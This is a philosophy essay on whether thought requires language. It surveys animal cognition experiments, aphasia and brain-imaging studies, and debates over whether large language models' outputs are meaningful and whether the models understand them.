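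Elisabeth Camp adds another condition in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009). On this view, a creature has concepts only if it can entertain many of the thoughts it could form by recombining its representations, and can do so without being directly confronted with what they represent. This second requirement is called stimulus-independence. If an animal formed representations only in response to things in front of it, it might recombine them as its surroundings changed, but only because of those changes.

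Camp's condition does not involve words, and some experiments on rats bear on it. In a study that Carruthers describes, rats explored a maze and found food in both a small dark room and a large white one. The next day, outside the maze, researchers fed them in a different large white room and shocked them in a different small dark one. When the rats returned to the maze on the third day, they went straight to the white room. They had never been shocked in the maze, so they must have combined what they learned there with what they learned elsewhere.

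Anthony Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions, each of which produced a different food. They then made the rats ill after the rats had eaten one of the foods. When the rats could next perform the actions, neither produced any food, yet the rats avoided the action that had produced the food linked to their illness, but only if they had tasted that food again in the meantime. Apparently a rat has to discover that it no longer likes a food before this can affect its choices. After that, it can act on a connection between an action and an absent food.

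These rats seem to represent absent things, at least when doing so is useful to them. Camp's condition also requires a wide range of such thoughts, and neither experiment shows how wide the rats' range is. The bee is a harder case because, although a bee that has followed a dance represents nectar it cannot see, the dance prompted this, and nothing suggests that the bee ever considers where nectar *might* be.

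### Can a thinker without words think about thoughts?

Even if rats think about absent food, they may be unable to think about thoughts. José Luis Bermúdez, who argued that thoughts containing NOT require a public language, bases that claim on a more general one:

1. A thinker can think about a thought only if the thought has a vehicle that the thinker can hold in mind and consider.
2. Only sentences of a public language are vehicles of this kind.
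3. So only creatures with a public language can think about thoughts.

This would rule out reflecting on one's own beliefs and attributing beliefs to others. Bermúdez does not think sentences in an inner code would help, because people have no conscious access to them. Creatures without language might still have simpler abilities that serve some of the same purposes.

Lurz (2007), in *In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts*, replies that the argument depends on an implausible empirical assumption. Lurz adds that, on one reading, a parallel argument would refute Bermúdez's own view that creatures without language can reason in simple ways about conditional states of affairs. On a more philosophical reading, Lurz suspects a confusion between a thought and its vehicle, or between the vehicle and whatever we use to keep the thought in mind. When the cyclist thinks about the road worker's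 belief that the bridge is closed, something in his brain has to represent her belief. It does not follow that he must inspect the vehicle of her belief, or any sentence, just as he can think about the bridge without having a bridge in his head.

Theoria (2026) reports that Daphne Bernués and Marta Jorba have criticised Bermúdez's later claim that people think about thoughts mainly through inner speech. They cite studies in which children aged four to six could think reflectively before they had developed inner speech. They also point out that an ordinary sentence leaves open exactly which thought it expresses. If unconscious processes settle which thought is meant, saying the whole sentence inwardly seems unnecessary. If they do not, the thinker would need to spell out the thought's logical form, which nobody's inner speech contains. Bermúdez replied by revising parts of the earlier view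 and suggesting that the children may have only a more primitive analogue of thinking about thoughts.

That suggestion may be right, but it needs independent support. If any success by a creature without inner speech counts as a mere analogue, no experiment could count against Bermúdez. The best-known evidence from animals raises the same problem. *Animal cognition and the evolution of human language* (Fitch, 2019) describes experiments in which monkeys could make a perceptual judgement for a food reward or choose a third option that guaranteed a smaller reward. They mostly chose the third option when the judgement was difficult. Critics suggested that the monkeys had merely learned a new perceptual category, such as "unfamiliar". But monkeys that learned the third option with colours used it appropriately as soon as researchers asked them to compare areas, so they were not relying on how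 the colours looked.

Fitch concludes that the monkeys represent their own uncertainty, and so have the representations of representations that philosophers like Davidson require. The transfer from colours to areas counts against the critics' explanation, but a weaker conclusion also fits the evidence. A monkey might respond to how hard it finds a choice, as a person might walk more slowly on ice, without having a thought about any belief. Bermúdez could accept that monkeys can do this.

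### Matching relations between shapes

Many experiments on structured thought have used baboons at a primate centre in southern France. The animals live in groups and can enter booths with touch screens whenever they like. A computer identifies each baboon by a microchip, and the baboon gets a little wheat for correct answers.

Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson tested whether baboons can match relations. A baboon first saw two shapes, which were either the same or different. After it touched them, two new pairs appeared, one with matching shapes and one without, and the baboon had to choose the pair with the same relation as the first. For example, after two triangles it should choose two squares over a star and a cross. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think*, six of the 29 baboons reached 80% correct, compared with 50% for guessing,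 after about two months and hundreds of thousands of trials between them.

A baboon might do well by looking for familiar shapes, so the researchers made this strategy fail in a second task. After seeing two triangles, a baboon might have to choose between two squares and a triangle with a circle. A baboon that looked for triangles would choose the wrong pair. Five baboons learned this task too. A year later, the successful animals relearned both tasks much faster. One needed 39 sets of 100 trials instead of 179, and another needed 17 instead of 154.

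The association describes the result as an "incontrovertible yes" to whether animals can perceive analogies without language. The result does show that a few baboons responded to something other than particular shapes. But two identical shapes also make a more uniform picture than two different ones, so a baboon could succeed by matching one uniform picture with another. We could call this a concept of sameness, but it would be narrower than ours, which applies equally to two melodies or two opinions. A better test would check whether the baboons could apply what they had learned to sounds. Fitch reports that honeybees passed a roughly similar test, in which bees trained to judge whether two colours are the same or different could immediately do it with patterns.

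### "Not yellow"

Sameness is a relation between things, while negation is an operation that produces a new representation from an old one. Dautriche, Buccola and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through the test case*, looked for negation in 24 baboons. Each set of pictures had four objects, combining two colours with two shapes, such as a throwing star and a letter A, each in yellow and in purple. A cue appeared first, for example a yellow circle, and then two of the objects, one of which earned a reward. The rule differed between conditions:

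- In the positive condition, the yellow circle meant choosing a yellow object.
- In the negative condition, it meant choosing an object that was not yellow.
- In the arbitrary condition, it might mean choosing a throwing star of either colour.

The researchers reasoned that if baboons cannot represent "not yellow", the negative rule should be as hard for them as an arbitrary one, or perhaps even harder, because baboons at first tend to choose whatever resembles the cue. On average, the baboons needed 17 blocks of 16 trials to learn the positive rule, 53 blocks for the negative rule and 87 for the arbitrary one. In a second experiment, they also learned that an extra visual element next to a familiar cue meant they should choose the objects the cue did *not* stand for. Dautriche and colleagues conclude that baboons can combine an operation with a cue.

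The order of difficulty has other possible explanations. Each set contained only two colours, so "not yellow" always picked out the purple objects, and a baboon could have learned to link yellow with purple. That link might be easier to learn than the arbitrary rule because it connects two colours, while the arbitrary rule connects a colour with a shape. The baboons might also have learned to avoid whatever looked like the cue. The second experiment makes these explanations less plausible, since the same cue now led to opposite choices depending on the extra element. But that element could work as a switch between two habits, "choose what looks like this" and "avoid what looks like this", whereas a thinker with the concept NOT can apply it to anything she can think.

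One way to separate these possibilities is to test whether baboons apply a rule to new colours and shapes. Reboul, Claidière and colleagues, including Dautriche and Fagot, did this at the same centre in *Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization* (2025). A horizontal bar above a picture meant "match the shape", and four small pentagons around the picture meant "match the colour". The baboons started with two colours and two shapes. Each time the baboons reached the required score, the researchers added another colour and shape, up to ten of each.

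Of 23 baboons, 15 completed the first phase, six completed the first four, and only one, Feya, completed eight. The baboons preferred pictures with new features, so they seemed to understand the rule when the correct picture had one. At the start of the second phase they scored 62% with new colours and 71% with new shapes, but their scores with old colours and shapes had fallen from at least 66% to about 50%. On colour trials with a familiar picture to match, they scored 61% if both choices were familiar, but only 28% if the wrong one had a new feature. They had probably memorised the right answer for each combination.

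Two simpler experiments, with one cue instead of two, produced no generalisation either. In a fourth, the researchers measured only how fast baboons learned to deal with new pictures. The baboons learned faster when the rule stayed the same than when it was reversed. Reboul and colleagues consider four explanations for the results of all four experiments: the attraction of novelty, too little training, memorising by rote, and a difference between implicit and explicit learning. Their results don't show which is correct.

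The faster learning fits the earlier findings, but it doesn't show that a baboon can apply a rule to a new case at once, as someone who understands "not yellow" can apply "not green". The evidence from labels is also weak. In *Behavioral assessment of combinatorial semantics in baboons (Papio papio)*, Medam and Fagot trained seven baboons on pairs of labels, one for a shape and one for a colour, and only one baboon understood new pairs.

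Failure with labels and cues might still reflect difficulty with signals rather than thought. Fitch argues that animals have many more concepts than they can communicate. Bees, for example, remember the colours of flowers for days, but their dances don't communicate colour. Researchers could also mistake skill with signals for structured thought. The New York Times (2025) reported that bonobos, perhaps to call for help, combine a high hoot that attracts the attention of distant companions with a low hoot they make when excited. This suggests that bonobos can combine signals, but a listener could respond to the combination without having a thought with two corresponding parts.

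### Four cups and a missing sticker

Reasoning by exclusion has a similar history. If food is in one of two cups and an ape sees that the first is empty, it will often choose the second. The ape may be reasoning FIRST OR SECOND, NOT FIRST, SO SECOND, or it might merely avoid the empty cup and take the only one left. Dautriche and colleagues mention another possibility, that animals manage such tasks with "proto-negation". They may have separate representations of *present* and *absent* that they treat as opposites, without a general operation that could negate any representation.

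In 2016, Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey designed a better test for children. The experimenter sets out two pairs of cups, hides a sticker in one cup of each pair, and shows the child that one cup in the first pair is empty. The other cup in that pair must have a sticker, while each cup in the second pair has an even chance of having one. A child who avoided the empty cup and picked at random among the other three would choose the certain one a third of the time. Children aged three to five chose it more often than that, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not do so reliably.

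In 2021 Stephen Ferrigno, Yiyun Huang and Jessica Cantlon reported that monkeys succeed at a task of this kind, with food as the reward. They concluded that reasoning from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" does not require language. Their result rules out mere avoidance of the empty cup, and the monkeys must have kept track of which cups belonged together. But they could have chosen the right cup by using probabilities. If a monkey gives each cup in a pair a one-half chance of containing food, seeing that one is empty should make it certain that the food is in the other. Michael Rescorla has argued that animals could reach such conclusions by updating probabilities on a mental map, without symbols for OR and NOT. The infants who seemed to work out that the ball was in the cup could have been matching remembered objects, but the monkeys did make an inference of some sort. The form of the representations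 they used remains uncertain.

Halina (2024) argues in *Animal Minds* that evidence from research on animal minds often fails to decide between rival hypotheses, despite the many strengths of current methods. More experiments can help, as the four-cup task did, especially when the rival hypotheses predict different choices.

### Do we know what an animal concept would be?

In *Animal Concepts. Content and discontent*, Nick Chater and Cecilia Heyes (1994) argue that the problem is more basic than the evidence, because nobody has clearly explained what it means for an animal to have a concept. Their target was a kind of experiment that became popular in the 1970s. In one example, pigeons learned to peck at photographs containing trees and then sorted new photographs correctly. It was natural to say that the pigeons had the concept of a tree.

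Aguilera (2011), in *Conceptos Animales*, presents the argument through the three psychological theories of concepts that Chater and Heyes discuss. On the first, a concept is a definition, as UNMARRIED, ADULT and MALE define BACHELOR. Chater and Heyes regard this as a theory about how words relate to a human language of thought, so it doesn't extend to animals without words. On the second, a concept is a set of remembered examples. Animals do remember examples, but comparative psychologists call the result stimulus generalisation and use it to explain behaviour without concepts. For example, a pigeon that earned food by pecking at one photograph pecks at similar ones. On the third, a concept is a prototype, a summary of the features that members of a category tend to have. Prototypes need not involve words, but Chater and Heyes see no way to tell an animal's prototype from stimulus generalisation.

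They also point out that psychologists who study people do not have to discover which concepts their subjects have, because they take the list from the words of a natural language. Someone who studies pigeons has no such list and cannot get one by borrowing English words such as "tree".

This problem is easy to miss. Following the psychologist Gregory Murphy, Fitch defines a concept as a non-linguistic mental representation of a class of things. This definition doesn't rely on language, but it doesn't explain what makes a pigeon's mental state represent trees rather than a certain leafy texture.

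Aguilera replies that Chater and Heyes alternate between two arguments. If they mean that concepts cannot exist without language, they need to show why the two are inseparable. If they mean only that the available theories are about people with language, psychologists can develop other theories. Aguilera also distinguishes how concepts are stored from what a creature must be able to do to have them. We have to answer the second question before we can investigate how an animal's concepts are stored, and we cannot answer it with a theory of how people store concepts.

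This is a convincing reply, and Chater and Heyes's argument already contains part of the answer. As Aguilera explains, they hold that stimulus generalisation does not amount to having concepts, because it groups things only by a shared response or reward. Concepts support inferences and let us put one thing into several categories. Both differences concern what a creature does with its representations, and we can describe them without mentioning words. Dickinson's rats, for instance, changed their choice of action after learning something new about the food, so they did more than repeat a rewarded response.

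Such tests cannot guarantee that an English word fits the animal's concept. The pigeon may sort photographs of trees perfectly without distinguishing real trees from plastic ones, and a baboon that passes a test of "sameness" may be matching uniform pictures. Carruthers suggests describing the animal's thought from the outside. We may not know how a chimpanzee conceives of termites, or whether it distinguishes them from ants, but we can still say that it believes, of the termites in this mound, that they are there, and that it wants to eat them. This identifies what the thought is about without attributing our concept of a termite to the ape. Further experiments, such as offering it ants, can narrow down what it distinguishes. Carruthers also denies that we must be able to think a thought ourselves before we can credit anyone else with it, since few people can think all of Einstein's thoughts.

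### Reasoning after losing language

Studying people who have lost much of their language avoids some of these problems, because we know what concepts they had before the loss. Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. People with severe aphasia may be unable to produce or understand sentences, though they often keep some words.

In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described S.A., a man with extensive damage to the left side of his brain. He understood many nouns but could not use grammar. If he heard "The lion killed the man", he could not tell who had killed whom. But he reasoned well about causes and passed tests that required him to work out what someone with a false belief would think.

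S.A.'s success is awkward for Bermúdez, because S.A. was thinking about another person's thought without being able to form the sentence that expresses it. Bermúdez could answer that S.A. still had some words, or that he was using an ability he had acquired through language. The second answer seems stronger, but Bermúdez would then have to concede that people can still think about thoughts after losing the ability to form such sentences, and so do not need public-language sentences as vehicles every time they do it.

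Varley and colleagues later tested three men with severe aphasia, including S.A., in *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005). All three could add, subtract, multiply and divide, although they had some trouble with number words. They treated 5 minus 8 and 8 minus 5 as different problems, even though they did not use word order to tell "The lion killed the man" from "The man killed the lion". They also dealt correctly with brackets, which require working out one part of a problem before another. A thinker evidently does not need a working grammar to handle structured symbols. But the men were reading and writing numerals, which are public symbols, so their arithmetic is not an example of thought without public notation.

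All of these men had spoken a language for decades. Their brains could have developed the ability to reason with the help of language and kept it afterwards, so their success does not show that someone who had never had a language could do the same. It does count against the view that having a thought consists in a *present* ability to use sentences. This is a difficulty for Speaks's account, which explains many human beliefs by the sentences people are disposed to accept. Suppose that the man who says "I have arthritis" has a stroke and no longer understands the sentence. He presumably still believes that he has arthritis. Speaks could explain this belief by what the man used to accept, or by what he would accept if he recovered. A philosopher who puts language first could likewise say that years of taking part in a community fixed the contents of the man's thoughts, and that those contents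 have stayed the same since.

Brain imaging lets researchers study people whose language is intact. They first find the areas that are more active when a person reads sentences than when that person reads strings of nonsense words. These areas are mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. The researchers then measure how active the same areas are during other tasks. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson review this work in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024). The language areas respond strongly to speech and writing but show little activity when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or think about what others believe, all of which engage other areas. From this and the evidence from aphasia, they conclude that language is not necessary for the kinds of thought that researchers have tested.

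Finding the language areas separately in each person makes the result more reliable, since their exact position varies from person to person. The result is strong evidence against the idea that people solve these problems by silently talking to themselves. It is compatible with Fodor's hypothesis, because the sentences of Mentalese could be elsewhere in the brain.

The scans record only what happens in one person's head, so they also cannot rule out a version of the language-first view in which the content of her thought depends on what other people mean by their words. Someone can work out her mortgage payments while her language areas are quiet, but she may be able to think about mortgages only because she belongs to a community that has a word for them. If Burge is right about arthritis, two people with identical patterns of brain activity could even have different beliefs.

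## Whether a language model means and understands its words

S.A. could work out what other people believed, although he could no longer understand a simple sentence. A language model is nearly the reverse case. It produces fluent sentences on almost any subject, but it is unclear whether any thought goes into them.

Suppose someone asks a model a question and it prints "Paris is the capital of France". Does the printed sentence have a meaning? Does the model mean anything by it? And does the model understand it? Other ways of producing the same sentence show that these questions can have different answers:

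| What produces the sentence | Does the output have meaning? | Does the producer mean that Paris is the capital of France? | Does the producer understand the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher answering a pupil | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sound engineer testing a microphone | Yes | No | Yes |
| A messenger who knows no English and has memorised the sounds | Yes | Arguably | No |
| A photocopier copying an atlas | Yes | No | No |
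| An ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence | No | No | No |

In an example that comes from Hilary Putnam, an ant leaves a trail that happens to spell an English sentence. The sentence has a meaning, but the ant has not used it. Some philosophers think that a language model likewise produces meaningful sentences without using them.

### Must somebody intend the meaning?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, treat the model much like the ant. They argue as follows:

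1. An output has a literal meaning only if its producer has the right intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these intentions and attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

Their best support for the first premise is a case about an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a baseball bat. Everyone else can see this, so they take her to mean the sports equipment, which would make her remark true. But most people would judge her remark false. Her intention apparently helps determine what "bat" means here, even though her listeners have good reason to interpret her differently. "Paris" is ambiguous too, since there is also a Paris in Texas.

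Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could have meant something else, so a speaker has to follow one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. To mean the animal by "bat", Sita needs only to have one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and to have said the word because of her concept of the animal. She doesn't need the layered intentions of Grice's analysis, or any thought that she could put into words.

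A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called a vector. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. They add that training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, and that engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans. They conclude that a model cannot register that its vectors stand for words, let alone what the words mean.

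The objection about vectors is true only of the first step of processing. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), later layers of the network keep revising each vector based on the surrounding words, so "bat" can have different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about baseball. Millière and Buckner also consider it a fallacy to infer that a network only predicts tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict them. None of this shows that a model has intentions. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves think that an intention can consist in a concept explaining the use of a word, and we cannot tell from the training objective alone whether a network contains anything like that. These arguments therefore do not establish their second premise, though it may be true.

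### Borrowing reference from a community

Perhaps a model's words can have meaning because of how people have used them. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defended this view in 2024 with the example of Luke, who reads an article consisting only of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke has never heard of Peano, and the sentence is false, because Gödel proved this. Yet when Luke repeats it, he says something false *about Peano*, because his use of the name traces back through other people to Peano. The words in a model's training text also have histories of use. If the model belongs to the community that uses "Paris" for the city, its "Paris" may refer to the city too, as it does when someone who has never been there uses the name.

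Saul Kripke, who proposed this picture of names, added that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to my pet aardvark, I am not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention must be very slight, perhaps no more than a general intention to be part of a linguistic community. They know of no clear argument that models cannot have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that such a general intention would not determine which kind of bat a speaker is talking about.

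Millière and Buckner describe two attempts by other philosophers to do without the intention. Koch thinks a model's design can replace it, because engineers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp thinks mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a word's reference.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history cannot explain its reference. Whenever people encountered H2O and called it "water", they also encountered oxygen, so both substances are part of the word's history, and that history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. We could add that people defer to chemists about what the word refers to, but Ostertag points out that chemists use "water" differently in different contexts.

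This is a good objection to the claim that reference consists only in a word's history. But Mandelkern and Linzen could rely on a weaker claim. Whatever made "water" refer to H2O, people were using it that way long before anyone built a language model, and a model might simply inherit that reference. They would still have to explain how a model inherits it, and whether this requires an intention, a suitable design or only repetition.

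### Photocopies and new sentences

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning, but only because the copier preserves the meaning Carson gave the text. To show that models do not preserve meaning, they imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If English\* texts had the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on them would presumably produce exactly the same outputs as one trained on English, so a model's outputs do not depend on what the words mean.

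But a photocopier would also copy a book in English\* exactly as it copies a book in English, and the copy would still mean what the book means in English\*. If a model's words get their meanings from a community, we should expect the same machine to produce words with different meanings in different communities. The example therefore does not show that the outputs are meaningless, though it does suggest that the workings of a model trained only on text cannot by themselves determine what its words refer to.

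More importantly, a photocopier reproduces sentences that somebody has already meant, while a model also composes new ones. The meanings of the words could explain what these new sentences mean, as Griceans say of sentences that nobody has used, but word meanings will not always resolve an ambiguity. If a model prints "A bat is stuck in the window" without any context, perhaps nothing makes the sentence about an animal rather than a baseball bat. The sentence might still have meaning and just be ambiguous, as it is in a list of example sentences.

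Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to explain why we can learn so much from a language model's outputs if those outputs mean nothing. They think we pretend a competent speaker produced the words and give them what they call an "ersatz" meaning. For example, if we ask whether any mammals can fly and the model replies that bats can, we take "bats" to refer to animals because this makes the reply relevant and probably true. This may well be how readers choose an interpretation. But people also use relevance to interpret one another, so using it to interpret a model does not show that the model's words had no meaning.

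### Relying on a language that already exists

Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* mentions several philosophers who credit models with linguistic ability but not with a speaker's intentions or awareness. One of them, Grindrod, argued in 2024 that we have been wrong to apply theories of how thoughts get their content. Under those theories, Grindrod doubts that learning to predict text gives a model's internal states the function of representing the world, because a model could learn to predict text in an invented language whose words stood for nothing. But the model's output is language, and an utterance can rely on an existing language for its meaning.

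Grindrod develops this idea in two ways. The first uses Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans divided a name's users into producers, who deal directly with the thing named and can add to the information that goes with the name, and consumers, who only pick up that information. Parisians are producers of the name "Paris". Everyone alive today is only a consumer of "Aristotle", but we can still use the name to talk about him. A language model would be a consumer of every name it uses. Evans also required speakers to intend to join a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later conversation might settle what an ambiguous word referred to.

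The other version uses Millikan's view that a sentence has a function of its own because earlier uses of it helped speakers and hearers. A new copy has the same function if that function helps to explain why the copy exists. The ant's trail has no such function, because its shape is a coincidence. Grindrod thinks the same is true of text from a program that chooses each word based only on the previous one, but that a large model's text does have the function, because training has made the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use the words where they did.

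The version based on Evans requires consumers to store information about Paris. That stored information looks very much like a state with content, and Grindrod's argument was supposed to do without such states. Millikan's version avoids this problem, though the difference between the simple program and the large model seems to be a matter of degree. Both versions bring in public language at the first step. This is not circular, because we are explaining the meaning of a piece of public language, not how its words first became meaningful.

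On Grindrod's view, we can give a definite answer to one of the three questions without answering the other two. The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" can be meaningful when a model prints it, even if the model means nothing by it.

### Taking part in giving reasons

Leighton reaches a similar conclusion from what people do with the output. If a model prints "Paris is the capital of France", readers can infer that Paris is in France and that Lyon is not the capital, and they can challenge the claim. In one example, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model lists the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When the user explains that they meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and mentions a replica of the tower with a cowboy hat on top. Leighton thinks that responding to challenges and corrections in this way is enough to take part in language, and that the output gets its meaning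 from a practice in which people draw conclusions from it, correct it and rely on it.

However, Leighton denies that models are responsible for what they produce. A person who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia is committed to that claim and takes it back when corrected. A model may apologise for the same mistake and repeat it in the next conversation. Leighton assigns the commitments to the people who develop, deploy and use the model. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) also starts from Brandom's account of meaning but draws a more negative conclusion. It argues that models do not take part in the exchange of reasons, because they only supply possible moves and people decide what those moves count for.

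The two sides disagree partly about what to call "taking part". Both accept that models undertake no commitments, and Brandom holds that asserting something requires undertaking a commitment. If he is right, a model can produce a meaningful sentence without asserting anything by it.

The repeated mistakes are weak evidence for this. A person with severe amnesia may also make the same mistake tomorrow, even if they were committed to what they said today. Leighton relies more on the idea that responsible speakers recognise their claims as their own. If this recognition helped to give sentences their meaning, the inferentialist would again be making meaning depend on thought. Leighton avoids this circle by requiring recognition only for responsibility.

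Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill also emphasise inference, but they look for it inside the model. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they defend a version of conceptual role semantics. We do not learn what a prime number or a quark is by seeing one, and text contains much evidence about how such concepts are related.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that even to mean "and", a word needs more than the right pattern of inferences. A lamp that lights only when two switches are on follows the same pattern, but it does not mean "and". The word expresses conjunction only if it joins things that can be true or false. This is correct, but it gives no new reason to think that a model's sentences cannot be true or false. If a model's sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has borrowed its meaning, "and" can join it to another sentence.

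### Two definitions of understanding

*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The two halves may not have meant the same thing by "understand". The thought-first and language-first views suggest different definitions:

- On the thought-first definition, someone understands a sentence if they connect its words with mental states that have their contents independently of those words.
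- On the language-first definition, someone understands a sentence if they have mastered its use, including what would justify it, what follows from it and how to respond to it.

Most people who understand "Paris is the capital of France" probably meet both definitions, so we rarely have to choose between them. Two famous thought experiments describe cases that seem to fit one definition but not the other.

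### The Chinese room

John Searle introduced the Chinese room in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a version in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and by following the instructions, the man sends out correct answers without knowing that they are answers. If a question asks for the capital of France, he sends out the characters for "Paris" but does not understand them. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so no computer can understand Chinese just by running a program.

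On the thought-first definition, the man doesn't understand the characters. He may have many thoughts about Paris, but nothing connects those thoughts to the characters.

According to the systems reply, one of six listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the man is only part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. But it may be a mistake to infer what the system understands from what the man understands. David Cole imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious and thinks only in Chinese. Together they could still produce a person who understands English and no Chinese. This is a good answer to Searle's inference, but it does not show that the system in the room understands anything. On the thought-first definition,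 a defender of the systems reply would still have to find states in the system that are about Paris.

The robot reply suggests connecting the program to cameras and limbs. Searle objected that the cameras would only send the man more symbols.

The language-first definition gives a very different result, because Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. The man has not mastered Chinese, but the whole system has mastered at least the written part of it. The system still lacks other uses of the language. For example, a Chinese speaker who sees a barrier across the road can say that the bridge is closed, and nothing in the room can do that. This matters less for "Paris is the capital of France", since most of us believe it only because of what we have read or heard.

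Searle later said the Chinese room argument shows that running a program is not enough for consciousness or intentionality, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument does not directly support this. Adding consciousness would not solve the problem either, since the man in the room is already conscious. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, gives the example of someone who copies hieroglyphs consciously and with a goal but need not mean anything by them.

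### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a thought-first definition of meaning to language models. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intention that people can use *e* to convey. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*. If a model is trained only on text, its training data contains the expressions but not the intentions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how they are paired.

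They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at detecting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often used to say that. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help. The octopus has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world, and it has no useful advice. Bender and Koller gave a similar question to GPT-2, a language model of the time, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

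The octopus story's prediction about what models could do is out of date. Millière and Buckner report that models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. Current models can also give sensible advice about bears and catapults. One reason is that they learn from far more than two people's messages, including many texts about bears, ropes and how to build things. On the language-first definition, these abilities are progress towards understanding. But Bender and Koller's argument about meaning does not depend on the octopus giving bad advice. On the thought-first definition, a model that gives good advice understands "rope" only if it connects the word with some state that is about ropes.

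Could a model form such states from text alone? Training can capture relations that the text never labels. Grindrod mentions the finding that the vectors for "man" and "woman" differ in roughly the same way as those for "king" and "queen", though this is still a relation among words. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that models find patterns only in how people describe the world, not in the world itself. The contrast is too sharp, because people's descriptions depend partly on how the world is. People often write that Paris is the capital of France because it *is* the capital. But a state can carry information about Paris without representing it, as the disjunction problem showed.

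### Images, tools and outcomes

Bender and Koller wrote about systems trained only to predict text. Engineers now also train many models on images, teach them to use tools such as search engines, and reward them for results, such as writing a program that passes its tests. The octopus could not have picked out a coconut from a row of objects, but a model trained on images can often pick one out from a row of photographs. It has mastered more of the word's use, so on the language-first definition it understands more than the octopus did.

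On the thought-first definition, images do not automatically help a language model mean its words. Searle could say that a photograph reaches the network as more numbers. Millière and Buckner think neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model to represent the world. In their view, this depends on whether training selected the model's internal states for representing the world. They cite Mollo and Millière's argument that training on human preferences can select such states, because people prefer factually accurate answers.

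A person who rewards a model's answer "Paris is the capital of France" for being accurate has to know what the sentence means. If this reward helps to determine what the model's states are about, their content depends partly on the meaning of an English sentence. This need not be circular, just as it need not be when adults correct a child for misusing a word, but the thought-first definition requires content that does not depend on linguistic meaning. Rewards for practical results can depend less on language, since whether a robot's gripper lifts a cup, for example, does not depend on what "cup" means.

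Grindrod thinks it would be odd if a relatively small extra stage of training gave a language model's states content they had lacked, when the earlier training on text produced most of the model's abilities. But the training that makes a system fluent need not be the training that gives its states content. A parrot could spend years learning to say "cup" and a few minutes learning to find the cup with the seeds in it, and those few minutes might be what connects the word to cups.

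### Borrowed meaning as evidence of thought

If a model's sentences can borrow their meanings, then someone who reads "Paris is the capital of France" on a screen is reading a meaningful, true sentence. It is tempting to go further and say that the model has answered a question, which it could not have done without beliefs. Millière and Buckner describe a careful version of this argument:

1. We are generally good at recognising when someone has answered a question, and we naturally say that models answer questions.
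2. Answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions.
3. So we have good reason to think that models have beliefs and intentions.

The argument uses "answer" in two senses. A printed timetable answers the question of when the next train leaves because the meaning of its words and numbers determines the answer, but it has no beliefs. A clerk at the station answers the question by telling you what she believes. Borrowed meaning shows only that a model can answer in the way a timetable does. Citing it as proof that the model has beliefs would create an evidential circle.

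A defender could point out that models are much more flexible than timetables, since they can rephrase an answer, explain it and respond to objections. Beliefs might best explain this flexibility, but we would have to compare that explanation with others. Our naturally calling the model's output an answer cannot settle whether the model has beliefs.

New names may provide better evidence, because a model cannot borrow their reference. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a model can draw a picture with keyboard characters and give one of its parts a name that nobody has used for that part before. They suggest that the model may have the necessary intention if attributing intentions to it best explains its behaviour. Pepp suggests that the model might need only a simpler ability to have a particular thing in mind.

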